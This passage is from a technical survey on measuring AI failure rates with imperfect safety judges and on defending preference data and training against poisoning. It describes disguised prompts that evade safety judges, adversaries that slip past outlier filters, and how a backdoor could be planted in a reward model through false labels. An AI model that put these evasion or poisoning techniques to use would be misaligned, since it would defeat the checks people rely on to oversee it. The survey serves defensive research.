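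A lower share of wrong labels can still be large compared with the failure rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two language models under attack. A human annotator had found 48 of them (4.6%) harmful. The evaluators mislabeled between 1.6% and 7.7% of all the responses, but they missed between 3 and 35 of the 48 harmful responses.

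These errors can reverse a comparison between models. Failure rates for Llama-2 and Llama-3 were 4.2% and 5.0% under the human labels, 4.4% and 1.9% under one evaluator, and 3.5% and 7.7% under another. The human labels came from a single annotator, and Wan and colleagues found that some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. A developer therefore needs to define failure before discussing the share of false labels.

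A developer cannot count on false "safe" labels and false "unsafe" labels to cancel out, though they sometimes do. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared an older judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human labels on 100 answers the judge had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. The judge was right about 93% of the answers, but 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe answers it had called safe, so 13% of its "safe" labels were false.

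The errors also cluster by type of case. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven specialized safety judges on 35,508 responses to Chinese prompts that disguised harmful requests in 21 ways. The judges caught 23% to 64% of the unsafe responses overall. When the prompt asked for a text whose lines began with the characters of a harmful phrase, no judge caught more than 14%, and the worst caught less than 1%. Other models produced most of the reference labels, and experts checked samples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but errors in those labels would not easily explain such a large gap between types of prompt. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges were worse at spotting unsafe financial advice than explicit violence.

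*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest human-labeled audit, reported the worst results. It collected 6,642 human-verified labels on responses from four open models, using five ways of eliciting harmful answers. A screening judge had flagged every response as harmful, but people agreed about only 1,437, or 22%. Four other judges were then tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average they did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Changing the score at which a judge calls a response harmful did not fix the problem.

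This does not mean that judges mislabel half of all answers, because the screening removed easy cases, such as plain refusals, and left those that had already misled one judge or were really harmful. Because of this screening, the audit also did not measure how many harmful responses the screening judge had missed, the number that matters most for an upper bound on a failure rate. The audit does show that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on difficult ones.

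Simpler evaluators can fail almost completely on some tests. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, a popular tool that attacks a model and reports how often the attacks succeed. Garak's default evaluators, mostly keyword rules, disagreed with a language-model judge on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories. In those 22 categories, the default evaluators matched a stronger verifier model 72% of the time, and the judge matched it 89% of the time. In one category, the default evaluator matched the verifier only 2% of the time. The verifier agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses.

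### When judge error can be treated as ε

A developer can treat judge error as a corrupted fraction if trusted labels on a random sample of the same test put an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. The counting bound then holds whichever labels are wrong, even if the errors are clustered or one-sided. But a judge with 10% errors cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. The developer can also use the trusted labels to measure the failure rate directly, and 300 of them with no failures already give an upper bound of 1%. For strict claims, the worst-case treatment of a judge therefore adds nothing to what the trusted labels already show.

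A tighter approach models the judge's two error rates separately. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978:

true failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6% of answers, the estimated failure rate is 1.2%. A one-point error in the specificity can change this estimate by about as much as the estimate itself. It falls to zero if the specificity is really 94% and rises to 2.3% if it is 96%.

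*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this uncertainty. If the judge flags a share t of unsafe answers (its sensitivity) and a share f of safe ones, it should flag a share f + (t − f)L of the answers from a model whose failure rate is exactly the limit L. The model passes only if the judge flags a smaller share than this, by a margin that depends on how precisely t and f are estimated from a human-labeled sample.

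Suppose the failure rate limit is 5%, the judge flags 90% of failures (t) and 5% of acceptable answers (f), and there are 300 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. A model at the limit would have 9.25% of its answers flagged on average, and the margin lowers the passing mark to about 7.0%. A model that fails 2% of the time would have 6.7% of its answers flagged on average, so it would pass only about 60% of the time. It would pass about 85% of the time if tested with the 300 human labels alone. Most of the margin comes from uncertainty about f, which more judge labels do not reduce.

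The same judge does help when failures are common. With a limit of 25% and a true rate of 15%, it meets the condition that Feng and colleagues derive for improving on human labels alone. Their guarantee is also weakest for rare failures, because it is only approximate when the human-labeled sample contains few failures. At a failure rate of 1%, a sample of 300 contains about three failures to estimate t from.

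*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the uncertainty by restricting t and f to plausible ranges and estimating them separately for cases where the judge is more or less confident. The version with separate estimates had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative. The method is useful for estimation, but its results can be biased if the ranges are wrong, so it does not certify a limit on the failure rate.

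These corrections all require the judge to have the same error rates in the test as in the sample used to measure them. The rates can differ if the developer measures the judge on one model and uses it on another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this practice as a source of serious bias, especially with weak judges. The rates can also differ if someone can choose the prompts. A judge that catches 60% of unsafe answers on average may catch almost none of the unsafe answers to the disguised prompts in the Chinese test, and an adversary could fill the test with such prompts.

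Selecting answers by the judge's verdict causes a similar problem. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers as harmful, and an attack generates 10,000 answers to a prompt and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. Even if every answer is safe, the judge will flag about 100, so the attack appears to succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge errors greatly inflated the measured success of an attack of this kind. Training a model to satisfy a judge can cause the opposite error, because it also rewards harmful answers that the judge mistakes for safe ones.

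Finally, a judge's error rate is irrelevant if the pipeline doesn't use its verdicts. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a company's food-ordering agent whose automated check reported no failures in 100 test conversations. Taken at face value, that result puts the failure rate below about 3%, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The judge often described such defects in its notes, but the check counted a conversation as a failure only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The check's sensitivity to the other defects was zero, so no correction formula could have recovered their true rate from its results.

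## Estimating many parameters at once from contaminated data

A failure rate is a single number, but training adjusts thousands or billions of parameters at once. At each step, the training algorithm computes a gradient for each record and averages the gradients. Each gradient is a vector, a list of d numbers showing how that record would change each of the model's d parameters. To protect this step from false records, a developer needs a robust average of whole vectors. The usual measure of error is the straight-line distance between the estimated average and the true one, in units of the honest data's standard deviation.

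### Why the median of each coordinate fails

The simplest robust method takes the median of each coordinate separately. Suppose the vectors have d = 10,000 coordinates, and those of the honest vectors follow independent bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An adversary supplies a fraction ε = 1% of the vectors and sets all their coordinates to 1. This moves each median by only about 0.013, but all 10,000 move in the same direction, so the total error is 0.013 × √10,000, or about 1.3. The ordinary average would be off by 1.0. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the error of the coordinate-wise median can grow in proportion to ε√d, and that most other natural extensions of the median share this weakness.

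Throwing out distant vectors does not help. An uncorrupted vector lies about √d = 100 from the true mean, because the ordinary deviations in its 10,000 coordinates add up. The planted vectors are also 100 away, and none of their coordinates is unusual on its own.

The Tukey median avoids the problem by choosing a point that is close to the middle of the data from every direction. For bell-shaped data, its error is of order ε, here 0.01, in any dimension. But computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time when d is large. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) quotes Peter Huber, the statistician behind Huber contamination, who complained in 1997 that the methods with the best guarantees seemed unable to handle even a regression with 2,000 records and 50 variables.

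### The filter algorithm

In 2016, two research groups independently published fast algorithms whose error barely depends on the dimension. One of them, the filter, has become the usual choice in practice. It works because outliers can move the average far only if many of them lie in the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction.

Suppose a share ε of the vectors moves the average by δ. Those vectors must lie, on average, about δ/ε from the true mean in the direction of the shift, so they add at least ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. If ε = 1% and the variance should be 1, a shift of 1 adds 100 to the variance, and a shift of 0.1 adds 1, which doubles it.

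The filter works as follows:

1. Compute the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in every direction, and find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is close to what honest data would produce, stop and return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each vector lies from the average in this direction, and remove the most extreme ones.
4. Return to step 1 with the remaining vectors.

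In the example above, the planted vectors lie 100 standard deviations out in the direction they share, while almost all honest vectors lie within four, so the filter removes every planted vector in one round. A cleverer adversary would place its vectors closer in, so that step 3 also catches honest ones. The removal rule must ensure that the filter still removes more outliers than honest vectors. For bell-shaped data, the filter finds a distance beyond which there are several times as many vectors as a bell curve allows. At least two-thirds of the vectors beyond that distance are outliers. Under weaker assumptions, the filter is limited to the most extreme fraction ε of the vectors and removes each with a probability proportional to its squared distance. On average, this removes at least as many outliers as honest vectors.

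The filter does not find every false record. Outliers that pull the average in random directions mostly cancel out and may stay in the data. They barely affect the average, but a developer cannot treat the remaining records as clean.

### Stability and error rates

The proof requires the honest data to be stable. A set of honest vectors is (ε, δ)-stable if, after removing any share of them up to ε, the remaining vectors have an average within δ of the true mean and a variance within δ²/ε of 1 in every direction. This ensures that no small group of honest vectors has a large effect on the mean or variance, since the adversary could delete that group.

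Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the honest data is stable and the largest variance in the corrupted data is at most 1 + λ, its average has an error of order δ + √(ελ). A developer can compute λ directly. For ε = 1% and a largest variance of 1.05, the second term is about 0.02. Stability is harder to establish because it concerns only the honest records, and the developer does not know which ones they are. The theory instead shows that a large enough random sample is very likely to be stable, with a δ that depends on how often honest vectors take extreme values.

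The table gives the resulting errors for d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, and roughly how many records each method needs. All figures ignore constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Honest data | Method | Error formula | Error | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, known covariance | Median of each coordinate | ε√d | 1 | 100,000 |
| Bell-shaped, known covariance | Tukey median (too slow to compute) | ε | 0.01 | 100 million |
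| Bell-shaped, known covariance | Filter | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | 100 million |
| Bounded fourth moment, known covariance | Filter | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | 10 million |
| Bounded variance only | Filter | √ε | 0.1 | 1 million |

More data does not reduce these errors, and matching lower bounds show that the filter is close to the best possible method. If we assume only that the variance is bounded, 1% of the honest vectors could lie 10 standard deviations out in one direction and contribute 0.1 standard deviations to the mean. An adversary who replaces them with ordinary-looking vectors removes the evidence of that contribution, so no method can guarantee an error much below 0.1 standard deviations.

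An adversary can also evade the filter when the data is bell-shaped. It can delete the most extreme 1% of the vectors along some direction, which removes about 8% of the variance in that direction, and replace them with vectors about 2.9 standard deviations out on one side. This restores the variance but shifts the average by about 0.03 standard deviations. The Tukey median does slightly better in theory. Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that no fast algorithm can match it under strong contamination, but at ε = 1% the difference is only a factor of about two.

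The assumption about covariance matters more. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyzes methods that gradually reduce the weight of suspicious vectors instead of removing them. These methods achieve the best possible rate without knowing how heavy the tails of the honest data are, but only if the covariance is known or the variance is the same in every direction. Otherwise, their error can rise to the order of √ε times the largest standard deviation. Earlier work suggests that no fast algorithm can avoid this with fewer than about d² records. Since developers do not know the covariance of honest gradients, an error of 0.1 is more realistic for training than 0.02. Learning the covariance robustly would take on the order of d²/ε² records, or a trillion in this example.

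Oliveira and colleagues also show that the number of records needed depends on the effective rank (the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction), not on d. If most of the variation in 10,000 coordinates lies in about 100 directions, the random error is that of a problem with 100 dimensions. This could help with gradients, though a developer would need trusted data to confirm it. The methods still require a limit on the number of outliers, and their guarantee holds only if that limit is below one-third of the data. Above one-third, this kind of step-by-step search can get stuck arbitrarily far from the best solution.

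### Tests on real data

In the first practical tests, Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the 2016 filter often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too cautious. After they tuned the thresholds, the filter's error on artificial data with hundreds of dimensions was close to the random error on clean data, while the error of earlier methods grew with the number of dimensions.

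The researchers also tested the filter on genetic data from Europeans. A 2008 study had found that plotting people by the two directions in which their genes vary most produces a rough map of Europe. A small number of corrupted samples completely distorted the map, and the filter restored it. This shows that the method can work on data that is not exactly bell-shaped, though the researchers chose the corruption themselves and judged success by how the map looked.

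Another difficulty is that feedback datasets often have few records per dimension. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested ten or so methods in this setting and found that the standard filter treats clean data as corrupted. The filter usually removes records when the largest variance in any direction exceeds 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.14 for ε = 1%. But with n records in d dimensions, chance alone raises the largest variance of clean bell-shaped data to about (1 + √(d/n))². This is 4 when there are as many records as dimensions and still 1.21 with 100 records per dimension, so the filter would keep removing honest records.

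Adding a term for √(d/n) to the threshold fixes this. With that change, the better methods had roughly the same error as the average of the honest data alone, even with very few records. The most consistent was a variant of the filter that scores each vector in many directions at once. Anderson and Phillips also averaged embeddings, the vectors that language and image models use to represent their inputs. On embeddings, the corrected methods often improved substantially on the ordinary average, but less reliably, because the distribution of embeddings can be far from bell-shaped. Most of the tests only added false vectors. When the adversary could also delete honest ones, every method had a consistent error.

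Given these results, the corrected filter is a reasonable tool for averaging embeddings or checking batches of feedback for coordinated outliers. The results don't guarantee anything for small datasets, because the proofs still require many more records than dimensions.

### Heavy tails and restricted adversaries

Extreme values can also come from honest sources. Some prompts produce much larger gradients than others, and a few honest raters use only the ends of a scale. Statisticians call data with many such values heavy-tailed, and long studied it separately from adversarial corruption. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2021) showed that the ordinary filter handles both problems together at close to the best possible rate.

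Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024) proved in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* that deterministic methods that withstand an adversary also protect against unlucky samples. If such a method gives a good estimate 90% of the time even after an adversary changes a fixed share of the records, its probability of failing on uncorrupted data shrinks exponentially with the number of records. This is because the method must work on every dataset within a certain number of changes of a good one, and almost every dataset that chance can produce lies within that distance. The best error rates for adversarial corruption and unlucky samples also match if a failure probability of τ is treated as log(1/τ) corrupted records. Reducing the risk of failure from an unlucky sample to one in a million therefore reduces accuracy about as much as tolerating 14 corrupted records.

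A method that works well on heavy-tailed data does not necessarily resist an adversary. Cherapanamjeri and Lee constructed one that is optimal for heavy-tailed data but protects against an adversary only if something else first removes almost all of the harmful outliers. The fact that a training method copes well with noisy gradients therefore does not show that it resists poisoning.

Other work tries to remove the bias floor by limiting the adversary. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" because of this floor, and notes that little is known about milder models in high dimensions. One exception is mean-shift contamination, in which each false vector comes from a bell curve with the same shape as the honest one but a center that the adversary chooses. The adversary can't control the random noise around that center, so with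 enough data an algorithm can subtract the effect of the noise and find the center that most of the vectors share.

*Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the first fast algorithm for this problem in high dimensions. It can reach any desired error a, even with 49% of the vectors corrupted, but the number of records it needs grows as 2^(1/a²), with an unknown constant in the exponent, and no method can do much better. If that constant is 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 10^30 records. The algorithm might still be useful when contamination is very high. With 30% of the vectors corrupted, the filter's error is about 0.3, and reducing it to 0.2 would take about 30 million records with the same constant. The mean-shift assumption suits feedback from people who honestly apply a different standard, but not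 from an attacker who can submit exactly the record they want.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies the same question for distributions other than the bell curve, and *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) describes another restricted adversary for which the error floor disappears. Both improvements depend on an assumption about what attackers cannot do, which a developer would have to justify separately.

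### Can a large model be both accurate and secure?

Replacing the ordinary average of the gradients with a robust average at each step can protect training, but El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that this cannot work for large models. They reason that secure training is at least as hard as secure mean estimation, because training combines vectors from many users. Honest users disagree with one another, which makes dishonest users harder to detect, and the possible error grows with the number of parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that a large model can be secure only with a large loss of accuracy.

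Their main theorem on poisoning concerns N users, f of whom are dishonest, who each submit a vector of length at most Δ. Suppose f users submit the same vector of length Δ and everyone else submits its opposite. If those f users are the dishonest ones, the honest mean (the mean of the honest users' vectors) is the majority's vector. If they are honest and the f dishonest users are in the majority, the honest mean is closer to the minority's vector by 2fΔ/(N − f). The data is identical in both cases, so every method of estimating the honest mean must be off by at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of them.

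El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply this to a model with 10^12 parameters and one dishonest user in a thousand. They assume Δ is about √d, or one million, so the error is at least 1,000. That is 0.1% of the length of each user's vector, or about 0.001 per parameter where a typical entry is 1. The proof places all the users' vectors on a single line, so it applies equally to a model with one parameter, and the relative error is f/(N − f) in any dimension. High dimension makes the error large only if a group of honest users can differ from everyone else by a distance that grows with √d.

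That depends on how honest users disagree. If their differences are spread evenly over all directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, their vectors still have a length of about one million, but with enough data the filter's error is of order √ε, or 0.03, instead of 1,000. In the theorem's bad case, the whole minority differs from the majority in the same way, so the standard deviation in that direction is about 63,000 and the filter's error is about 2,000, consistent with the theorem.

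Feedback data does contain such minorities. Raters who share a religion, a dialect or a political view may all prefer responses that most others reject, and their records could look exactly like those of raters paid by a company to promote its product. Disagreement is therefore an obstacle for small models as well as large ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that an honest majority makes training secure if all honest users draw enough data from the same distribution. They consider that condition unrealistic for language, which is fair for opinions and taste but less so for questions with agreed answers. Their proposed remedies, such as verifying that each data provider is a real person and building secure public datasets of human judgments, rely on information from outside the records.

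### Must training solve mean estimation?

Secure training is as hard as secure mean estimation when the method has to work on every learning problem. One such problem is to find the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the users' vectors, and the solution is their mean. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that robust mean estimation and robust learning from disagreeing users are equivalent in this general sense.

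A developer, however, trains one model for a purpose they choose. They can leave out contested topics, look for responses that most raters accept instead of averaging everyone's preferences, or replace ratings with a fixed rule when a program can check the answer. The theorem does not directly cover these cases because the developer is no longer estimating the mean of all honest users. El-Mhamdi and colleagues could answer that a model that ignores minority preferences is less accurate, which is the trade-off they predicted. That answer is strong for a system meant to reflect all its users, such as one that recommends content, but weaker for a rule against helping people make weapons, where the developer sets the standard instead of averaging opinions.

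### How dimension defeats some defenses

In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) makes a more specific argument about dimension for linear and logistic regression, which score an input by multiplying each of its D features by a weight and adding the results. The training data has H honest records and P poisoned ones, and the training algorithm combines their gradients with one of two common defenses. The clipped mean shortens long gradients before averaging them, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

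Hoang proved that these defenses can fail completely once D ≥ 169H²/P². In these models, each honest gradient points along the features of its own record. When there are many features, that direction is almost at right angles to the direction in which the model should move, so honest gradients mostly cancel out. When all H honest gradients are scaled to length 1, the length of their sum is only about 12H/√D. To hold the geometric median at a target model of their choice, the attacker needs P gradients that equal zero there, with P at least the length of that sum. The attacker can easily produce them by drawing features from the same distribution as the honest ones and labeling them as the target model would.

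With one poisoned record for every 100 honest ones, the formula gives a limit of about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that larger linear models trained on data from the web are "highly insecure". But the theorem also requires H ≥ 6,272 × D ln D, which at that size means at least 150 billion honest records. A variant for smaller datasets requires P ≥ 728√(H ln D). With a million honest records and 4,096 parameters, this comes to about two million poisoned records, so in this case the variant does not cover an attacker who controls a minority of the data. The proof also shows only that training would stay at the attacker's target once it got there, not that it would get there from an ordinary starting point.

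At realistic sizes, Hoang's experiments are more worrying than the theorem. Adding two poisoned records to 5,000 honest ones seriously harmed a linear regression that used a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each coordinate. On two standard sets of small images, increasing the number of parameters first improved the results and then made them much worse, even when at most 1% of the data was poisoned. However, the attacks inserted false gradients directly, which an ordinary rater can't do, and the regression tests also scaled them up by a large factor. Hoang estimates that label flips, where the attacker cannot choose the features, do about √D times less harm.

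Results on linear regression suggest that some reasonable defenses avoid this problem, although Hoang suggests that it may affect all of them. Cherapanamjeri and Lee cite an estimator whose error under strong contamination is of order √(d/n) + √ε when the features are well behaved and all honest records follow the same rule. With 1.7 million parameters, 150 billion records and ε = 1%, this comes to about 0.1. An attacker who could steer Hoang's two defenses to any target could therefore move this estimator only slightly. High dimension defeats weak methods of combining gradients, but a developer can choose a better method. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) describes linear regression under strong contamination as well understood, in both the accuracy that is possible and the speed of computing an estimate.

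The better methods are still impractical for a whole language model. For a model with 7 billion parameters and ε = 1%, the filter's guarantee under bounded variance needs on the order of d/ε = 700 billion records, unless the effective rank is far below the number of parameters. The developer would also have to compute a separate gradient of 7 billion numbers for each record at every training step.

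### From parameter errors to behavior

These theorems bound the error in a model's parameters, but that error is a poor guide to the model's behavior. Very different parameters can produce identical outputs in a neural network, for instance when two internal units are swapped along with all their connections. A lower bound on the parameter error therefore does not prove that the model behaves badly.

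An upper bound on the parameter error does not prove that the model behaves well, either. Consider a linear reward model with 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a parameter error of 0.02, the filter's best rate in the table. A typical response's score is off by about 0.02 points, which hardly matters. But if a response's feature vector, which has length 100, points in the same direction as the error, the score is off by 0.02 × 100 = 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this turns an even choice between two responses into an 88% preference for one. With the more realistic parameter error of 0.1, this response's score is off by 10 points, enough to override almost any real difference in quality.

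An attacker who chooses both the direction of the error and the later prompt can therefore plant a backdoor in a model that meets the best possible bound. A bound on the error for every input would limit this, but when the dimension d is high, it is about √d times weaker than the bound for a typical input.

### A small reward head on trusted features

Developers can reduce d by training only a small part of the reward model. They freeze the parameters of a language model they trust and use the vector it computes for each response as the features. They then learn only a linear reward head, with one weight per feature, from the preference pairs. This is logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two responses in each pair, the kind of problem Hoang studied. It is more restrictive than the usual practice of refitting the whole language model.

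Suppose the features have 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for a model with about 8 billion parameters. The developer has 42,500 comparisons, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, and ε = 1%. If the linear regression rates carry over to this problem, reducing the features further to 256 dimensions has these effects:

| | 4,096 features | 256 features |
|---|---|---|
| Records the filter needs (d/ε) | 410,000 | 26,000 |
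| Random error, √(d/n) | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Error from corruption, √ε | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest effect of the corruption on one score | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |

Only the smaller head has enough data for the filter's guarantee. Having fewer features does not reduce the parameter error caused by corruption, but it limits how much that error can change any single score. The larger head's scores could change by 6.4 points, enough to turn an even choice into a 99.8% preference, compared with 1.6 points and an 83% preference for the smaller head. The smaller head is safer, although an attacker could still reverse close decisions. It is also likely to miss some distinctions that raters care about, a modest version of the trade-off that El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe.

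The developer can gain more protection by writing the prompts and responses, so that raters control only the labels. Grouping gradients by rater may also help, because the guarantee then depends on the share of dishonest raters instead of the share of false records, and a rater who submits thousands of comparisons counts only once. Hoang conjectures that if each rater supplies m records, the number of parameters at which his attack works rises about m-fold. But the sample size is then the number of raters, and even the 6,400 annotators behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* are fewer than the filter would need for 256 features at ε = 1%.

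All of this assumes that the features are trustworthy. If someone poisoned the language model during pretraining, its features may respond strongly to a trigger, and a few false labels could then train the head to reward that trigger. The developer must also use trusted data to choose the 256 dimensions, since an attacker who can influence that choice can keep the direction they need for the attack.

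The guarantee also covers only the reward model, not the language model trained with it. Reinforcement learning tends to find the unusual responses whose scores the corrupted head inflates most, so a reward head that is accurate on typical responses can still train a language model to behave badly. A developer who relies on the bound should check the head on the responses that the trained model produces.

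## When most raters may be dishonest: using a small trusted set

The filter and similar methods rely on false records being a minority, which a developer cannot always assume. One person may run most of the accounts that vote on a public chatbot, or most of a vendor's "raters" may be copies of a single language model. Guarantees for these cases depend on the reliable fraction α, the share of raters assumed to be honest, which may be well below one half.

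### Why the ratings cannot show who is honest

Suppose 30 of 100 raters are honest and an adversary controls the other 70. The adversary can copy the honest raters' ratings, shuffle which item each rating belongs to, and submit the result from 30 of its accounts. These fake raters agree with one another exactly as much as the honest raters do and appear to make mistakes at the same rate. The adversary has enough accounts left to build a second fake group with a different shuffle. The developer then sees three equally coherent groups of 30 and cannot tell from the ratings which one is honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) uses this argument to show that ratings alone are not enough when α is below one half. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same point about numerical data, half of which could be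 a shifted copy of the other half.

Preference data has a similar symmetry. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, trained a reward model that also learns a trust weight w for each rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(w × (r(A) − r(B))).

The model ignores raters whose weight is near zero and reverses the preferences of raters whose weight is negative. Changing the sign of every score and every weight leaves all the probabilities the same, so the data fits equally well whether a given group of raters is honest or always lies.

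The training procedure of Hosseini and colleagues follows whichever group of raters is larger. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, it always recovered the right ranking. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it never did and instead learned the reverse ranking. A language model trained on those scores would learn to produce the responses the honest rater liked least.

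Raters who answer at random do much less harm than raters who lie consistently. In simulations of every possible mixture of ten raters, the procedure was right about 99% of the time on average when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. That average includes mixtures in which most raters answered at random, so the procedure can work even when honest raters are a minority, as long as they outnumber the adversarial ones.

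If two judges give different verdicts on the same answer, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact to build an alarm with no false positives. It computes every combination of accuracies that fits the observed disagreements. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applies the method to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a public test of chatbots. The disagreements proved that two judges could not both be more than 46% accurate on all three kinds of verdict. But the alarm does not identify which judge is at fault or detect judges that agree on a wrong answer.

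### A short list and a trusted set

Charikar and colleagues offer two ways around the symmetry. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. In semi-verified learning, the developer also has a small trusted set, drawn from the same distribution as the honest data, and uses it to find the right answer.

The list can be short because each candidate answer needs a share α of the data to support it. If the candidates are far apart, their supporting data barely overlaps, so only about 1/α candidates are possible. With α = 0.3, that is about three, as in the example of the 100 raters. False data either resembles the honest data and cannot move the honest group's answer far, or differs from it and supports a separate candidate.

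Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m trusted records. The two approaches are closely related, since an algorithm that needs only five trusted records can also produce a list. With α = 0.3, about one in 411 random groups of five untrusted records is entirely honest, so the developer can run the algorithm on several hundred such groups and keep every result as the list.

*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) treats the trusted set as an extreme case of data in which some records are more likely to be false than others. Estimation is generally impossible if every record has at least a 50% chance of being false, but a few records that are certain to be true can make it possible.

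### How accurate can the list be?

Even the best answer on a short list may be inaccurate. For bell-shaped data with the same known variance in every direction, earlier algorithms returned about 1/α candidate means, and the best of these had an error of order √log(1/α) standard deviations. With α = 0.3, that is about 1.1 standard deviations, ignoring constant factors, which is more than ten times the filter's error when 1% of the data is false. A larger trusted set does not help if every candidate is that far off.

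Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can contain a much more accurate estimate. A list of length L of about exp(log²(1/α)/τ²), up to a constant in the exponent, is enough to guarantee one candidate within τ standard deviations of the true mean, and no method can guarantee this with a much shorter list. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions.

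The algorithm chooses from the list, so nobody has to read it. For any two candidates that are far enough apart, it projects the average of the trusted records onto the line between them and checks which candidate is closer. It then returns a candidate that wins all of its comparisons. Every comparison uses the same trusted records, so the developer needs only about log(L)/τ² of them. With α = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, and ignoring constants, the list has about 330 candidates and the developer needs about 23 trusted records. Estimating the mean of 4,096 features from trusted records alone would take about 16,000.

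The saving shrinks as the developer asks for more accuracy. At τ = 0.1, the list has about 10^63 candidates, and choosing among them takes about 14,500 trusted records. For the reward head with 256 features, reaching the same accuracy without the untrusted data would take about 25,600 trusted records, so the untrusted data saves less than half of them.

The algorithm also needs an impossible amount of untrusted data, because the bound includes a term of exp(L), which is about 10^143 records even at τ = 0.5. No developer could run it today at useful accuracy, and the result covers only bell-shaped data with a known covariance. The result is useful mainly as evidence that the number of trusted records does not have to grow with the size of the model.

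### Finding the best items with a dishonest majority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar studied a task closer to a feedback pipeline. A manager has a large collection of items, such as model responses, and wants to find the best fraction β of them. Each rater scores a few items from 0 to 1, and only a fraction α of the raters are reliable. The manager can rate some items too, and these ratings are the trusted set.

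The reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they should form one large cluster. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist, and the manager can test each of them. The difficulty is that two raters who each see a few items from a huge collection will probably have none in common, so the manager cannot compare them directly. The algorithm gets around this as follows:

1. Assign items to raters at random, and arrange the ratings in a matrix with one row per rater and one column per item. Most entries are blank.
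2. Estimate a second matrix, M, which shows the items that each rater would put in the top share β after seeing all of them. The algorithm chooses M to match the recorded ratings as well as possible, subject to two limits described below.
3. Have the manager rate a random selection of items, and score each row of M by how well it matches those ratings.
4. Average the best-scoring share α of the rows, and convert the average into a definite set of items by randomized rounding.

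The first limit in step 2 concerns the rank of M, roughly the number of different patterns needed to describe its rows. Reliable raters agree, so their rows should be almost identical and form a block of rank one. Limiting the rank directly would be hard to compute, so the algorithm instead limits the nuclear norm (the sum of M's singular values), which makes step 2 a convex optimization problem that can be solved efficiently. This limit makes the rows share information, which fills in the blanks and averages out individual mistakes. It is also the only way dishonest raters can affect the honest rows, and the main technical result of Steinhardt and colleagues bounds that influence.

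The second limit allows each row to select at most a share β of the items. Without it, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave top marks to only 10%.

### The cost in ratings

Let τ be the acceptable loss of quality. If there are as many items as raters, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that the chosen items are on average at most τ worse than the true top share β, provided that

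- each rater rates at least about 1/(βα³τ⁴) items, and
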